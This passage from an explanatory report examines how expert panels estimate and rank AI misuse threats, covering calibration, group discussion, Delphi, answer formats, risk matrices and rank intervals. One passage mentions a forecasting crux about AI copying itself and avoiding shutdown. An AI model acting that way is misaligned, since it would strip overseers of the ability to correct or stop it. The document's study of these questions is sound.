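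Loss figures suit the standard method well because they are quantities published every year, so predictions can be checked against them. But an expert could predict the FBI's figure well and still misjudge the actual amount of AI-enabled fraud, since some victims don't report it or don't notice that AI was involved.

Benchmark questions resolve quickly, but an employee of an AI company may already have seen an unreleased model's score. Organisers should ask about such conflicts and exclude the affected answers from the scoring. The bigger problem is that accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over to the threats. Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, so a good record on benchmarks isn't a reason to give someone's judgments about laboratory work more weight.

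Trial outcomes are the most relevant to uplift, but trials are expensive and rare. One trial can supply several questions, since organisers can ask about each task with and without AI, but the answers aren't independent. If laboratory work is harder than everyone thinks, all the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. Organisers therefore learn less about experts' accuracy from ten questions on one trial than from ten questions on ten trials. They should also ask directly for the ratio between the success rates with and without AI, since the virologists who forecast Active Site's trial did worst on the rates but best on the ratio.

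Questions whose answer is probably zero make poor calibration questions, because the standard method treats each answer as a continuous distribution and can't easily score an expert who gives zero as both the lowest value and the best guess. Two of the reef questions had this problem. When Hemming and colleagues changed how they handled the zeros, the typical statistical accuracy of every linear pool rose above 0.53. "How many people will die in AI-assisted biological attacks next year?" would be a bad calibration question for the same reason, though it looks like the most relevant one.

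A panel could score its members separately on fraud, AI capabilities, laboratory work and attack success, and use each score only for the matching part of the estimate. Ten questions for each part would make 40, which is a lot to ask of busy specialists. Even then, the panel would have no score for how well its members estimate the chance of an attempt, because none of the questions in the table tests whether an expert can predict what attackers will decide to do.

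### Why ten questions can't test a judge of rare events

Ten questions are enough to identify some very poorly calibrated experts. Cooke simulated an expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 60 percent of the time. With ten questions, this expert has a 54 percent chance of a calibration score below 0.05, and only a 14 percent chance of scoring higher than a perfectly calibrated colleague. Smaller faults are much harder to detect, and even 50 questions can't reliably distinguish a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth 80 percent of the time.

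Accuracy is even harder to check for rare events. Suppose one expert gives each of ten possible attacks a 0.1 percent chance of happening this year, and another gives each a 1 percent chance. The attacks are independent of one another, and none happens. The chance of that outcome is 99 percent if the first expert is right and 90 percent if the second is. The result favours the first expert by a factor of only 1.1, although their estimates differ tenfold.

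| Number of questions | Chance that nothing happens if 0.1% is right | Chance that nothing happens if 1% is right | Factor favouring 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 2.5 |
| 300 | 74% | 5% | 15 |

If one of the ten attacks happened, that would favour the second expert by a factor of about nine. But even if the second expert is right, the chance of seeing any attack is less than 10 percent, so organisers would nearly always learn almost nothing from the exercise about which expert to believe.

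Switching to quantities doesn't solve this. A 5/50/95 range doesn't show how an expert distributes the 5 percent of probability above the 95th percentile. Two experts could give identical ranges on every calibration question, and get the same scores, while one thinks an outcome in that tail is ten times as likely as the other does.

When a rare event has many similar potential targets, organisers can ask how many will be hit instead of whether a particular one will be. For example, they can ask how many of 1,000 named water utilities will report a successful cyberattack in a year. An expert who thinks the chance is 0.1 percent for each utility should expect about one report, and an expert who thinks it is 1 percent should expect about ten. If the attacks are mostly independent, a single year of reports could show which estimate is closer. If one flaw in shared software could expose hundreds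 of utilities at once, comparing the estimates would take more years.

No similar count exists for engineered epidemics. A panel can use calibration questions to identify the virologists who best judge how often a laboratory step fails, and could reasonably give them more weight on that step. But those questions can't show whether an expert who puts the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 1 percent is a better judge than one who puts it at 0.1 percent, and that tenfold difference is large enough to change the threat's rank.

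## Does discussion correct errors or spread them?

Calibration questions can't identify who is right about an engineered epidemic, so many organisers rely on discussion instead. Supporters expect experts to share evidence that only one or two of them had, which should bring their average closer to the truth. Critics expect experts to copy one another's mistakes, so that averaging no longer cancels those mistakes out, though both can happen in the same meeting.

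### What convergence does to an average

Page's formula implies that the average of ten unbiased experts, each with a variance of 1, has an expected squared error of 0.1 if their errors are uncorrelated, but 0.55 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The ten correlated experts are therefore less accurate on average than two independent ones, whose expected squared error is 0.5.

This is the critics' main argument, but it leaves something out, because discussion changes the variance of each expert's error as well as the correlation. Suppose ten experts start with independent errors, and each then moves 70 percent of the way to the group's average. The correlation rises to 0.5, but each expert's variance falls to 0.18, and 0.18 × 0.55 is 0.1 again. The average hasn't moved, so it can't have become less accurate. It does become less accurate if everyone moves towards one randomly chosen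 member instead:

| | Before discussion | All move 70% towards the average | All move 70% towards one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the answers | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Average squared error of the individuals | 1 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Squared error of the average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Chance that all ten err in the same direction | 0.2% | 18% | 54% |

(The last row assumes bell-shaped errors.) Someone who saw only the final answers would find the same close agreement in both cases, although the average's squared error is five times larger in one. Even when convergence doesn't make the average less accurate, it makes the panel's range misleading. The truth almost always lies between the lowest and highest answers before discussion, but it lies outside them at least 18 percent of the time afterwards.

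The results in the last column would be much better if the member everyone followed had seen a relevant laboratory trial. So the effect of discussion depends on whom people follow and whether they have a good reason to follow them.

### Seeing other people's numbers

The critics' best-known evidence comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. The researchers split 144 Zurich students into groups of twelve, seated them in separate cubicles and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's answers on another two, and nothing on the rest.

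When students saw others' answers, their own converged and they became more confident, but the error of the group's average fell only slightly. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's answers. The researchers measured this by counting how many of the twelve answers were below the truth and how many were above it, then taking the smaller number. Seeing others' answers lowered that number by about one, out of a maximum of six.

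"Undermine" overstates this result, because the average didn't get worse. If the spread of a group's answers falls while the error of its average stays the same, the members' own errors must have fallen. In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) cites a reanalysis by Farrell that confirmed this, and argues that the experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement in the average. The students learned from one another, and the people most at risk of being misled were outsiders, who might have mistaken the narrow final range for precision.

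Becker and Devon Brackbill ran a larger experiment, which they published with Damon Centola in 2017. They placed 1,040 people in online networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Participants then saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own twice. Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

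In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the error of the group's average answer fell by 10 percent and the typical individual's error by 23 percent. The standard deviation of the answers fell by 43 percent, so a panel that judged its accuracy by how closely its members agreed would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Among people who saw no one else's answers, the average didn't improve.

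In other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else, and the group's average didn't reliably improve. Its error fell by 43 percent when that person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group away.

The averages in the equal networks improved because people with larger errors revised their answers more, which gave the accurate people more influence. Organisers can't count on this. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) later had 100 groups of 20 people exchange numerical estimates. The average improved in only 45 groups, which is consistent with chance. Groups tended to improve when their less accurate members were more willing to revise, and to get worse when those members were more stubborn.

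On some questions, people who are wrong resist changing their minds. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, a laboratory test of a version of the Delphi method, calls a question tricky if people are likely to answer it confidently but wrongly. Trickiness strongly affected how accurate the groups became, and most of the learning came from participants who had said they were undecided. Questions about AI threats may often be tricky. Before Active Site's laboratory trial, the median forecasts implied that AI would more than double beginners' success rate, but the trial found no increase on its main measure. If the forecasters had discussed the question beforehand, they would probably have become more confident in the wrong answer.

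### Talking it through

Becker and colleagues also gave another 100 groups three minutes in a chat room. The group's average improved in 54 percent of them, but the result depended heavily on the members' first answers. Discussion improved the average 69 percent of the time when most first answers were on the same side of it as the correct answer, and only 40 percent of the time when most were on the other side. A group was also more likely to improve if its most talkative member had started on the same side as the correct answer, although talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else.

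This matters for rare catastrophes, where most estimates are low and a few are very high. On the panel that gave threat Y chances of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 10 percent, three of the four estimates are below the average of 2.6 percent. Suppose one member persuades the others to move 70 percent of the way towards their estimate. If that member gave one of the three low estimates, the average falls to between 0.8 and 0.9 percent, and threat X, at 1 percent, overtakes Y. If that member gave the 10 percent estimate, the average rises to 7.8 percent. So if each member is equally likely to be the persuasive one, Y loses first place three times out of four, even though nobody has learned anything new. A lower average after discussion therefore doesn't show that the panel has corrected an exaggeration.

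Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, defend unequal influence in such cases. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that concentrated influence reduced the group's error when the first estimates included a few enormous ones. In the Zurich experiment, the students' first estimates of the number of assaults in Switzerland averaged 135,051, while the true figure was 9,272. The median was 4,000 and the geometric mean was 6,039, so using either in place of the mean would have removed most of the error without letting anyone dominate. Both remedies help only if the very high answers are mistakes, and the fourth expert may be right about an engineered epidemic.

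One clear advantage of conversation over exchanging numbers is that a member can share evidence the others haven't seen. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether people do this. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two each had four good and four bad. When every member read all the points, the groups chose A 83 percent of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

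In another version, each member read only two of A's good points but all four bad ones. They also read all four of candidate B's good points but only one of the bad ones. Together, the four members still had the complete profiles, so a thorough discussion would have revealed that A was the best. Instead, the groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support at the start. Members' later recall suggested that the discussion had mostly reinforced their first impressions.

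Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it. In a group of four, a fact that everyone knows then has a 76 percent chance of coming up, compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one member knows. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer. On a threat panel, the members will probably spend most of their time on reports they have all read, and may never hear about laboratory experience that only one of them has and that should change the others' minds.

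*Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook fewer of the facts that only some members know if they believe the problem has a demonstrably correct answer. A panel on engineered epidemics can't believe that, but its organisers could ask each member, before the meeting, to write down privately what they know that the others probably don't.

### Delphi panels and forecasting teams

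The Delphi method avoids some of these problems because members answer privately first and nobody can dominate by talking. In 12 of 16 studies, Delphi panels were more accurate than the averaged answers of people who never communicated. They were less accurate in two and tied in two. If the methods were equally good, Delphi would be more accurate in at least 12 of the 14 studies that didn't tie less than 1 percent of the time.

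The evidence that Delphi beats ordinary meetings is weaker. It did better in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two, and luck alone would produce a result that good about 11 percent of the time. It also hasn't consistently beaten other structured methods. The laboratory versions differed from the original in important ways, including how much the members knew and what feedback they received. These studies are a good reason to prefer Delphi to a plain average on ordinary questions, but they provide little evidence about how well it works when specialists judge rare attacks.

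Teams also did well in the Good Judgment Project, the research group that first identified superforecasters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 world events over two years. Belonging to a team that shared information and discussed its reasons was one of the main predictors of accuracy. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) also concluded that teamwork improves forecasts.

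*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* disputes that conclusion. It reanalysed the data with a model that estimates each person's underlying ability, and argues that uncontrolled differences in method affected the original result. A difference in timing, for example, could matter because an event is easier to forecast the day before than two months before. Even if the teams were better, their members could use hundreds of resolved questions to learn which colleagues to trust, and a panel on engineered epidemics doesn't get that feedback.

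### The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 domain experts who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The question covered every way this could happen, including deliberate misuse.

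The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing to one another and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Even this small convergence may overstate the effect of the arguments, because the organisers had chosen people with extreme views, who would probably have given somewhat less extreme answers the second time anyway. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

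In the institute's tournament the year before, slow written exchanges and high dropout might have explained why neither side moved. That explanation doesn't work here, because the participants engaged for dozens of hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well. What they mostly achieved was to locate the disagreement:

| Median answer | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
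| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century and gave similar chances of severe harm in the long run. They disagreed mainly about how soon that harm would come. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

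The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5 percent. The institute points out that if a single question could be expected to settle much of the dispute, the two sides would already disagree less.

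Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. It is sensible for one person to take this into account, since trusted colleagues may have learned something new. But if everyone on a panel waits for the others to change their minds, the panel has fewer independent opinions than members.

The collaboration was still useful because it showed that the dispute was mostly about timing. An official who received only the average, about 10 percent, would not know this and would have a figure that neither group believed. One sceptic thought that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. That may be right for deciding whether to act, but it doesn't help an official who has to rank AI against other threats.

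### What a panel should record

The malware pilot shows that a group can agree without being accurate. On the fourth exercise, each of the two groups was close to unanimous, but their averages were about 25 points apart, so at least one average was wrong by 12 points or more. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have seen no sign of the problem.

Counting how many people change their minds doesn't show whether discussion corrects errors. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between changing an opinion and improving it. In its forecasting experiment, group size affected how likely people were to revise their answers, but not how much the revisions improved them.

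When nobody can check the answers, organisers have to judge a discussion by how people reached them. They should keep these records:

| What to record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Private estimates, ranges and reasons before anyone talks | How much the experts disagreed before they influenced one another |
| Each member's confidence before the discussion, and their calibration score | Whether the confident members are the accurate ones |
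| How much each member said | Whether one person pulled the average |
| The reason for each revision | Whether the person learned a fact, corrected a misreading or followed the group |
| Final estimates from two or more groups that never met | How much the answer depends on who was in the room |

The most useful of these records are the reasons for revisions. Finding a misplaced decimal point, or hearing about a laboratory trial for the first time, is a good reason to change an estimate. A participant who writes "everyone else was lower" has added no evidence, although deferring to the group may still be sensible. Some people won't know why they changed their minds or won't want to admit it, so organisers should compare the stated reasons with the record of what the group discussed.

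Organisers should also publish the averages before and after the discussion, along with the original spread. If two threats change places and the records contain no new fact or corrected mistake to explain the change, readers have little reason to trust the second order more than the first.

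## Can a panel's answers support a rank order?

Even if the experts on a panel never influence one another, the ranking of the threats can depend on how the organisers ask for answers and turn them into a list.

### The same people, two answer forms

The Forecasting Research Institute added a public survey to its report on the 2022 existential risk tournament. The 912 college graduates surveyed gave median estimates of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

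In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked them to give their estimates by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

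The order stayed the same, but this isn't reassuring, because extinction caused by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. The survey doesn't show whether two separate threats would have kept their order, but it does show that a threat estimated in percent shouldn't be compared with one estimated as 1 in X.

The follow-up changed the answer form and the examples at the same time. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, gives some evidence that the examples mattered. When the organisers removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list, perhaps meaning only that the risk was very small.

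The answer format alone can also change people's estimates. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) found a strong effect in three experiments that compared "1 in x" with "x in 100,000", and showing people comparison risks didn't remove it. Comparison risks did reduce the worst overestimates of rare events, but they changed estimates for more common events less. Adding them to a questionnaire could therefore move an engineered epidemic down a list without much change to the estimate for fraud.

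One reason may be that the same probability feels different in different formats. People tend to see a 5 percent chance as less risky than a 1-in-20 chance, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone with a fixed sense of danger would then give a higher number when answering in percent, as in the public survey, though this could hardly explain a factor of 750,000. People also judge rare events inconsistently. Morris, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, says they usually treat a tiny probability as zero but overrate it once they are asked to think about it.

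An institute employee argued that the answer form may affect experts and superforecasters less, because many experts had settled views before the survey and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. When Karger gave the interview, nobody had tried the follow-up on either group. Karger proposed testing answer forms on rare events with known frequencies. Asked for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she said 1 in 70,000, and Karger put the answer at about 1 in 50,000. One person's guess is not enough to show which form produces the most accurate estimates, but a few hundred could be. Until someone has done this for AI threats, organisers should use one form for the whole list and ask part of the panel in another, to check whether the order changes.

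### A percentage that wasn't a probability

A dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025 shows that a survey's organisers can misread an answer. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The organisers first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

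Those are different quantities. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance. She expects 95 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15 percent to choose it even if it doesn't. Her forecast of the average share is

0.10 × 95 + 0.90 × 15 = 23 percent

A colleague who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 percent of the panel to disagree would give the same answer. The critique that started the dispute, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compares the question to asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. A sensible forecast of that share is close to 0 or 100 percent, whatever the chance of an eruption.

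By 2 December the institute had corrected both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now says the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors defended the question because the organisers can score forecasts against the panel's future verdict. That is an advantage, since people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. But some respondents probably made the same mistake as the organisers, and correcting the text doesn't fix their answers.

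Such a question can be worded better. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists before 2100. Organisers can score that answer, and it is a probability, though of the panel's verdict rather than of the event itself. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar scenarios but asked people for their own probability of each. The average economist gave 61.4 percent to moderate or rapid progress, which leaves 38.6 percent for slow progress. The earlier panel had expected 28 percent of its members to choose "slow". The two surveys had different respondents, so the gap can't be attributed to the wording alone.

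A threat panel could make the same mistake by asking what share of experts will regard AI-enabled bioterrorism as the greatest danger in 2030. The answer would be a forecast of opinion, so multiplying it by a death toll would give a meaningless number.

### What rating scales lose

Many organisers avoid probabilities and ask for a rating from 1 to 5. This is quick, and people who would hesitate to write "0.2 percent" will tick a box. But experts can mean very different things by the same word. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in an interview that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and put the chance at about 15 percent. On a scale of words, she might have ticked "low", the same answer as someone who meant one in a million.

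Numerical bands fix that problem, but averaging the ratings can change which threat ranks first. Suppose 1 means below 0.1 percent, 2 means 0.1 to 1 percent, 3 means 1 to 10 percent, 4 means 10 to 50 percent and 5 means anything higher, with a value on a boundary going into the higher band. The four experts who gave threat X a 1 percent chance would all rate it 3. Their chances for threat Y, of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 10 percent, would become ratings of 1, 2, 2 and 4, which average 2.25. X therefore ranks first, although the plain average of the probabilities puts Y first, at 2.6 percent.

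The ratings reverse the order because each step on the scale multiplies the probability. Averaging them is roughly like taking a geometric mean of the probabilities, which reduces the influence of a single high answer. Organisers who average ratings are therefore choosing a pooling rule, probably without noticing. They also lose the information needed to try another rule, since a rating of 3 could mean 1 percent or 9.9 percent.

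### How a risk matrix can reverse an order

A risk matrix has ratings of likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell has a colour or a score. Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2008 that such a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose an agency rates each threat's yearly chance as low (below 1 percent), medium (1 to 10 percent) or high (above 10 percent). It rates severity as low (fewer than 100 deaths), medium (100 to 10,000) or high (more than 10,000). Low, medium and high earn 1, 2 and 3 points, and the agency multiplies the two scores.

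| Threat | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 9,000 | 81 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| B | 1.1% | 110 | 1.2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| C | 9% | 9,000 | 810 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

B scores twice as high as A, although A's expected death toll is 67 times larger. B also ties with C, whose expected toll is almost 670 times B's, a fault Cox calls range compression. He estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

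The matrix does worst when severe threats are rare and common threats are mild. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that a random order can be better than the matrix's order in this case. In the following example, a chance above 50 percent counts as high, as does a loss above $500 million. Each low rating scores 1 point and each high rating scores 2.

| Threat | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Matrix score |
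|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and cheap | 65% | $100 million | $65 million | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| In between | 40% | $350 million | $140 million | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Rare and costly | 10% | $650 million | $65 million | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The threat with the largest expected loss comes last. The same happens with any list where each threat's chance and its loss in billions of dollars add up to 0.75, because the threats in the lowest cell have the largest expected losses. A random order would get about half of the comparisons between those threats and the others right. Real threats don't follow this rule exactly, but in AI misuse, too, the more likely threats generally cause smaller losses, with frequent fraud at one end and engineered epidemics at the other.

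A government may reasonably fear one disaster with 10,000 deaths more than 100 disasters with 100 deaths each, so defenders of matrices can argue for giving severity more weight than expected loss does. That argument wouldn't justify placing B above A, because A is nearly as likely and kills 80 times as many people.

A better-designed matrix produces smaller ranking errors. If every band on both axes covers a factor of ten, with no open-ended bands, and the organisers add the two scores instead of multiplying them, a threat that scores at least two points more than another always has the larger expected harm. A threat that leads by only one point can still have the smaller expected harm, by a factor of almost ten. But anyone who can place a threat in the right bands already has rough figures for its likelihood and damage, and could multiply those instead.

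### Four ways to obtain an order

A panel that can't give credible probabilities may still be able to say which of two threats is worse. The table shows what it would take to rank ten threats this way.

| Method | What each expert does | Work for ten threats | What the answers leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores each threat on a scale | 10 ratings, or 20 for likelihood and severity | Differences within a band |
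| Direct ranking | Sorts the whole list | One list, with all ten threats in mind at once | How far apart neighbours are |
| Paired comparison | Picks the greater of two threats | 45 choices | How much greater it is |
| Best–worst choice | Picks the greatest and least of four threats | 20 choices, if each threat appears in four sets | The order of the middle two in each set |

Rating takes the least effort, but experts who consider everything serious can give every threat a 4 or 5. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes another problem, from a project on cancer of the oesophagus. Specialists marked several probabilities on one line from 0 to 1, and seemed to space the marks to look good on the line. They were also uncomfortable with how little guidance the scale gave them. Among the other formats, imagining a hundred patients with a rare combination of features was close to impossible,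 and choosing between lotteries took too long for a study that needed thousands of answers.

Direct ranking forces experts to distinguish between threats. It works well for a short list, but with 20 or 30 threats, experts usually know what belongs at the top and bottom and fill in the middle with little thought. Unless the organisers allow ties, the ranking also doesn't show when an expert couldn't separate two threats.

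Paired comparison asks for the easiest judgment and needs the most of them. A list of n threats has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 20 threats would take 190 choices. Organisers can reduce the burden by giving each expert only some of the pairs and fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns every threat a positive strength so that

chance that an expert picks i over j = strength of i ÷ (strength of i + strength of j)

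Suppose two thirds of the experts consider ransomware a greater threat than phishing, and two thirds of another group consider phishing a greater threat than voice cloning. The model then gives ransomware, phishing and voice cloning strengths of 4, 2 and 1. It predicts that 80 percent of experts would pick ransomware over voice cloning, even if nobody has compared the two.

An official can't divide a budget in proportion to these strengths, because they measure how consistently experts choose one threat over another, not how much the threats differ. If every expert thinks one attack has a 1.1 percent chance of happening and another has a 1.0 percent chance, they will all choose the first, and its relative strength will be infinite. If the experts split evenly over two threats that differ a thousandfold in expected harm, the strengths will be about equal.

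Paired comparison can also expose confusion. An expert may rank fraud above malware, malware above an epidemic, and an epidemic above fraud. Such a cycle usually means the expert judged some pairs by likelihood and others by the number of deaths, so the organisers should have specified which criterion to use.

Best–worst choice is a compromise in which experts see a few threats at a time and name only the greatest and the least. In a set of four, those two choices settle five of the six pairs. Organisers can rank the threats by how often experts chose each one as greatest minus how often they chose it as least, or fit a model similar to Bradley–Terry. For long lists this is probably the best use of experts' time, and the panel could use the hours saved to make proper estimates for the five or six leading threats.

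All four methods rank threats without measuring how large each risk is, so the top threat could still be negligible. One remedy is to put familiar risks on the same list. Morris mentions a plan to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. Some of the familiar risks should be much lower than any plausible answer, because the public survey suggests that some people will choose the lowest risk they see.

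### Agreement and repeatability

Kendall's W measures how closely several people's rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical lists. With m experts and n threats, organisers add up the ranks each threat received and calculate S, the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average. Then

W = 12 × S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

Suppose three experts rank four threats as follows:

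| | Threat 1 | Threat 2 | Threat 3 | Threat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second expert | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Third expert | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5, so S is 35 and W is 0.78. W is this high mainly because every expert ranked the same threat last, which accounts for more than half of S. The experts disagree about which threat comes first, which is what an official most needs to know. The interpretation of W also depends on the size of the panel, because random rankings by m experts give an average W of 1 ÷ m. A W of 0.33 is no better than chance with three experts, but with 30 it would be clear evidence of some shared view.

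To measure repeatability, organisers ask the same people again after a few weeks and calculate the test–retest correlation between the two rankings. For ranks without ties it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

A high correlation between two rankings can hide important changes. If each pair of neighbors on a list of ten swaps places (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), every threat moves and a new one ranks first, but the correlation is still 0.94. Experts who remember their earlier answers will also look more consistent than they are.

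The Carnegie Mellon researchers tested their deliberative ranking method, in which people study the same fact sheets before they rank, on 218 risk managers. They found reasonably high consistency between the rankings people made directly and those calculated from the weights they gave to each attribute. Different individuals and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Both results were weaker for a set of hazards that the researchers called high-variance. The findings are encouraging, but they don't show whether people would give the same rankings at a later date, and the hazards were those of an imaginary school. The agreement may not extend to AI threats, because experts would dispute the fact sheets themselves.

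### When two threats should share a place

A bootstrapped rank interval shows whether the panel was large enough to separate two neighbours on the list, which high agreement doesn't show. To calculate it, organisers draw a new panel at random from the real one, allowing the same expert to appear more than once, and rank the threats again. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range of positions each threat holds in the middle 90 percent of draws.

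Suppose ten experts estimate next year's expected losses from three kinds of AI-assisted attack, in millions of dollars:

| | Each of four experts | Each of the other six | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against hospitals | 80 | 40 | 56 |
| Malware against water utilities | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Voice cloning against small firms | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Hospitals come first on average, though six of the ten experts put utilities first. In a redrawn panel of ten, hospitals stay ahead if at least three members come from the other four experts. This happens in 83 percent of draws, and utilities lead in the other 17 percent. Both threats therefore have a rank interval of 1 to 2, while voice cloning is always third. The organisers should report hospitals and utilities as tied for first place, followed by voice cloning.

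If 40 experts were split in the same proportions, utilities would lead in fewer than 2 percent of draws, and the organisers could rank hospitals first.

To test how stable a ranking is, organisers should resample whole experts rather than separate answers. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. If an expert's pessimism raises every estimate equally, it makes the averages less certain but doesn't change the order. Resampling the answers separately would therefore make the order look less certain than it is. Organisers should also publish how often one threat ranks above another, because overlapping intervals can hide a consistent order. Rank intervals of 2 to 4 and 3 to 5 overlap, even if the first threat is ahead in 97 percent of resamples.

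A rank interval built from best guesses is still too narrow, because it treats each expert as certain. *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel disagreed widely and also expressed substantial uncertainty about the future of AI. Organisers can include each expert's uncertainty by drawing a random value from each selected expert's range every time they redraw the panel.

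Few policies need a strict rank order. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) groups the likely sources of a major AI-driven harm into tiers. Cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most common answers, followed by military systems, while transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation formed a secondary tier. An official choosing between two threats in the same tier can compare the cost of defending against each, which is usually much easier to estimate than either threat's rank.

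## How well do the large surveys rank AI risks?

The Forecasting Research Institute's tiers sort the possible causes of a single kind of harm event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of harms. In a three-round Delphi survey, 272 experts were asked how much harm each of 24 AI risks, from biased decisions to weapons, would do by 2030. The core team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran the survey between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026.

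### Who answered

The experts came from 37 countries. The team emailed people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. It also approached professional networks and opened a public form for self-nominations. It could track responses only for the emails and nominations, where 163 of 826 people (20 percent) completed the survey. The other 109 or so respondents presumably came through the networks and the form.

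Every participant needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. In total, 214 people, or 79 percent, completed all three rounds, a high share for such a long questionnaire. By comparison, about half of the experts dropped out of the 2022 existential risk tournament.

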